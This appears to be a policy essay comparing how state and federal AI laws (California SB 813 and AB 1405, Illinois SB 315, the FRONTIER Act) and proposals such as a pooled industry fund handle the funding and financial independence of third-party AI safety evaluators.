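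Fewer than three reports may have disclosed payment, since a report could get the point by describing only how the auditors were chosen. However, the sample is small and old, and METR has since disclosed the free computing it received in at least one report.

The same team examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws and companies' own safety policies, and found that most gave little guidance on rigorous reporting. A company could probably have complied with many of them without disclosing who paid for a test.

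Some evaluators will object that this information is confidential, but the proposal allows redactions and lets evaluators describe their staff's backgrounds anonymously and in aggregate. For example, an evaluator could disclose, without naming anyone on its staff, that two of its five testers used to work for the company.

### California's two laws

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The act creates a state-recognised category of private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists the bill's source as Fathom, the nonprofit that wants government to license evaluators.

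An IVO may charge a company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. These terms are close to Apollo's. The agency must also consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company. The act doesn't explicitly ban an IVO from owning stock in the company or limit how much of its income may come from one client. The agency could add such rules to its criteria, and much of the act's effect on independence will depend on whether it does.

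METR's six employees embedded at Anthropic use the company's hardware, offices and internal systems. If the agency counted that as "operational dependence", it would disqualify the evaluators with the best access. The agency could avoid this by not counting whatever an evaluator needs to examine the company, while still counting the company's help with the evaluator's other work.

The act also doesn't mention free credits. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is a large sum for one investigation, about 5% of METR's total spending in 2024. METR took no fee, so the investigation would seem to satisfy a ban on result-based pay, but free credits are hard to call payment at market rates. The agency will have to decide whether an IVO may accept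 them.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on funding changes that bear on its independence. The first report can come no sooner than 12 months after the agency designates the IVO. The act doesn't require the IVO to give amounts, and the IVO may redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redaction. An IVO might well argue that its prices are trade secrets.

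A new donor with a large stake in Anthropic should appear in this report, but an existing donor who buys such a stake might not, because the IVO's source of funding would not have changed. The agency could close this gap by asking IVOs to report any changes they know of in what their main donors own.

Companies don't have to hire an IVO, but if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit, and some may look for a lenient one. They will also have a say in the standards, because the agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies alongside safety experts. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to write rules that suit only itself, but does less to stop them from agreeing on rules that suit them all.

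A second law, AB 1405, will regulate individual auditors more tightly. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. An auditor must turn down an audit if any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" could reasonably make the auditor less independent.

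This wording is broad enough to cover a consulting firm that also sells the company's products. If Accenture conducted a covered audit of Anthropic, the state could ask whether the two companies' other business makes an independent audit unlikely. The rule might even apply to an auditor that depends on a donor with a large stake in the company, although the summary doesn't mention donors. How far the rule reaches will depend largely on what the agency considers reasonable. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions don't have to follow the law's independence rules. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

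AB 1405 also stops auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they take part in its audit. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after finishing. Under the final wording, an auditor could start discussing a job with the company the day after the audit ends, and hoping to do so would be a reason to be lenient. An evaluator can still require the 12-month wait in its employment contracts where local law allows it.

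AB 1405 has an enforcement process, unlike a policy on an evaluator's website. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. But evaluators that only test models may fall outside both laws. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and a test of whether a model can help make a weapon doesn't obviously fit that definition.

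### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as a set of documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

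Under the Illinois law, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result. The pay rule will probably change little, because Apollo already refuses result-based pay and OpenAI reportedly doesn't offer it.

The ban on financial interests could matter more, depending on what counts as a financial interest. Shares in the developer clearly count, but an ordinary fee can't, because the law allows fees. Epoch, which owns AI stocks, might have to sell some before it could audit a company such as Google. If the ban has no minimum, an auditor with $1,000 of Alphabet stock through an index fund would have the same problem.

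It is less clear whether the rule covers other business between the two firms, which the September letter on embedded evaluators proposed banning. A consulting firm that sells a developer's products may not have a "financial interest" in the legal sense. The rule also seems to miss donors. If Jaan Tallinn gives money to METR and owns part of Anthropic, the interest in Anthropic is his, not METR's.

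### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is a bill that would apply nationally. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two systems of outside checks, with different rules on money.

The first is an annual audit for any developer that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The terms closely match those in Illinois. The developer may pay the auditor, but the pay can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest". The auditor must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, such as having worked for the developer, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions,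 within 30 days. Neither has to disclose how much the developer paid.

The second system covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess the company's safety measures continuously and report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time.

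An IVO would have to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a licence, and could lose the licence if it stopped being independent. This is more demanding than independence from one client. Taken literally, it is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, since the IVO's clients would be AI companies and would presumably pay it. The department would have to decide how much industry income an IVO could receive and still count as independent. It could cap the share of an IVO's income that comes from any one client, exclude firms that sell the industry other services, or require only a signed declaration.

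The department would also have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Of all these texts, the bill comes closest to covering an evaluator's donors, but it doesn't mention what those donors own or specify whether the reports would be public. The explicit ban on result-based pay appears in the rules for annual audits but not in the section on IVOs, so the department would need to add it there.

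The bill would also require large developers to tell the government who owns them, but this would do little to help someone trace a donor's stake in an AI company. A privately held company would have to name only owners with at least 5%, and a listed company only those with at least 50%. Now that Anthropic is listed, the rule would not reveal Tallinn's stake or the one held by Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. The government would have to publish only the list of companies that have filed, not the names of their owners.

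### How the texts compare

The table gives the answers for each text. The entries for AB 1405 and Illinois are based on official or law-firm summaries, which may leave out details.

| Text | Defines financial independence | Disclosure of fees | Ownership and other business | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit cards (proposal) | No | Asks how auditors were paid | No ban | Yes, as funding sources |
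| California SB 813 | In general terms; agency to add detail | Changes in funding sources, without amounts | No explicit ban | Yes, if they affect independence |
| California AB 1405 | By what would reasonably impair it | Not mentioned | Bars both if they would impair independence | Possibly |
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest or result-based pay | Not mentioned | Bars ownership; other business unclear | Not mentioned |
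| FRONTIER Act, annual audits | No financial interest or result-based pay | No | Bars ownership; other business unclear | No |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | Left to regulations | Funding sources and revenue, to the government | Left to regulations | Yes, as funding sources |

An evaluator that followed METR's rule against company money could easily comply with the payment rules in all of these texts. None of them caps the share of revenue that can come from one client, so a paid evaluator could comply with most of them while earning half its income from a single client. FAR.AI's 10% limit is stricter in this respect.

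In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, companies pledged to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary and leaves open who pays. Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out situations in which a company needs an independent assessment. The code also calls for free access to the model, which would spare evaluators the cost of running it, but someone would still have to pay their staff.

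### A common fund paid for by companies

All of these rules try to limit the damage when a company pays its own evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie instead propose an AI Assessment Fund, so that companies no longer pay their evaluators directly. The fund would collect money from the leading AI companies, then choose and pay the evaluators. Anthropic favours either pooled or government funding in the long term.

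A July 2025 proposal gives the example of each company contributing 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. Five companies paying $30 million each would provide $150 million a year, about twice the commitments METR announced in August 2026. The contributions would rise automatically as companies spent more on AI.

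Capital spending is an imperfect basis, though. A company that builds its own data centres has high capital spending, while one that rents computing from a cloud provider may record much of the same cost as an operating expense and pay far less into the fund. The FRONTIER Act's definition suits this purpose better because it counts all spending on AI development, whether or not the company treats it as an investment in its accounts.

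An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for evaluators, such as experience and good security, and approve a range of test methods. After a set period, an evaluator would have to move to another company, as auditors of UK-listed companies do. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

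One objection is that the companies would still control the money. The proposal suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, should bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. A company that disliked the fund's choices could threaten to leave. If one of five equal contributors left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and the others might question whether to keep paying.

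An independent nonprofit could run the fund, as the Meridian Institute originally ran the AI Safety Fund. This would prevent a company from vetoing a particular evaluator, but not from leaving the fund. If companies committed to several years of contributions in advance, a threat to leave would take years to have any effect. A law requiring contributions would be stronger, and would also cover companies that would rather not join.

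The fund would also create a new dependence. An evaluator that falls out with one company today can work for another, but if a single fund paid for nearly all evaluations, an evaluator that fell out with the fund's managers might find no other work. The managers could also favour fashionable methods or people they know. Assigning evaluators to companies by lottery, as in the Gujarat trial, would limit this. So would reserving some of the money for evaluators to test whatever they think the fund has missed.

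Even a well-run fund couldn't force a company to admit an evaluator. If Google refused the fund's choice, the fund could only send someone else or make the refusal public. Koivula and Tlaie accept that evaluators need sufficient access as well as money. Contributors could agree in advance to admit any evaluator who meets the fund's standards, with a short list of permitted reasons for refusing.

### Paying evaluators from public money

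A government could instead pay evaluators from taxes or a levy on AI companies. A public agency would choose the evaluator, and a company couldn't cut off the money by cancelling a contract. The legislature or the ministers in charge of the agency would then have that power.

None of the US provisions described here funds evaluations this way. Under AB 1405, auditors pay the fees, and the fees in the FRONTIER Act cover the cost of registering developers.

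The main practical objection to these laws is that they take effect slowly. SB 813 gives its agency until 2028 to write criteria, audits in Illinois start the same year, and California's register may not open until 2029. A company that releases a model every four months would release about seven between September 2026, when California passed its laws, and January 2029. Anthropic and Accenture, by contrast, could start as soon as they agreed on terms.

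An agency could work quickly by signing contracts with several evaluators in advance, with prices and security checks already settled, and ordering a test within days when a company announces a new model. Until the agency exists, a common fund could pay for the work and later hand over its contracts. Companies might accept this arrangement more readily if their contributions counted towards a future levy.

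A levy also doesn't fully protect evaluators from politics. AB 1405 puts auditors' registration fees into a special fund, but the agency can spend the money only when the Legislature appropriates it. If evaluators were paid the same way, a legislature that wanted to please AI companies could withhold the money without repealing the levy. A law could prevent this by letting the agency spend the levy without further legislative approval for a fixed period, perhaps five years.

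### Licensed evaluators competing for clients

Under a licensing system, the company is still the evaluator's client, but the evaluator also answers to the government. The FRONTIER Act would let a company choose among licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) and presumably negotiate the fee. Fathom argues that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods, whereas fixed rules will fall behind the technology. It also wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

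Competition could just as easily reward leniency. If four IVOs have licences, a company can ask each how it would approach the job and hire the one that seems least strict. The bill's section on IVOs sets no minimum contract term, so the company could also switch IVOs after a harsh report, and the new one would know that was why it was hired.

Under the bill, an IVO would risk losing its licence as well as its clients. The government could revoke the licence if a model the IVO approved turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the company ignored, so it would have a good reason to put bad news in writing. The government could also order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, and Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent the IVOs are.

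These threats work only if the government is likely to catch a lenient IVO. Suppose an IVO earns $30 million a year, including $5 million from a client that will leave unless the IVO approves its weak safety plan. The IVO loses $5 million if it refuses, but it loses its licence and all $30 million if it approves the plan and gets caught. It would therefore make more money on average by approving the plan if the chance of being caught is below one in six. If the client supplied half of the IVO's income, that threshold would rise to one in two.

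In this example, the required chance of detection equals the client's share of the IVO's income, so a revenue cap lowers the detection rate that government checks must reach. If no client provided more than 10% of the IVO's income, the government would need to catch only one lenient approval in ten to remove the financial temptation. Catastrophes are too rare to expose bad IVOs that often, so most of the deterrence would have to come from repeat assessments.

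Lawsuits would add little deterrence. The bill protects a licensed IVO from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A small evaluator might be unable to get insurance without this protection, since one catastrophe could cost billions of dollars. But the protection leaves licensing as the main check on IVOs' honesty.

Some in the industry think the checks are already too strict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft Great American AI Act, which also included licensed IVOs. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same effort, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

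The table shows who would have power over the evaluator under each proposal.

| | Common fund | Public money | Licensed IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the money comes from | A share of companies' AI spending | Taxes or a levy | Presumably fees from the company assessed |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The fund | A public agency | The company, from a licensed list |
| Who could cut it off | The fund, or companies that stop contributing | The legislature or ministers | The company by switching, or the government by revoking the licence |

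A legislature could combine parts of all three. Gujarat's permanent system, in which plants pay a fixed fee to an auditor they didn't choose, suggests how:

> The agency assigns each developer a licensed evaluator for three years and sets the fee. The developer pays the agency in advance, and the agency pays the evaluator regardless of the findings. A developer that wants a different evaluator must give its reasons, which the agency publishes. No evaluator may earn more than 20% of its income from one developer. Each evaluator publishes its income from every developer and the name of every donor who supplied more than 5% of its income. It asks these donors whether they own shares in any developer it assesses, and publishes their answers.

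The 20% limit would be hard to meet at first, because an evaluator would need at least five developers as clients or substantial other income. A new evaluator could have two or three years to comply. The agency would also need separate lists for different subjects, since a team that is good at testing models for hacking ability may know nothing about biology. Some assignments would be predictable because each subject would have only a few qualified evaluators, but the developer could no longer reward an evaluator for a mild report by hiring it again.
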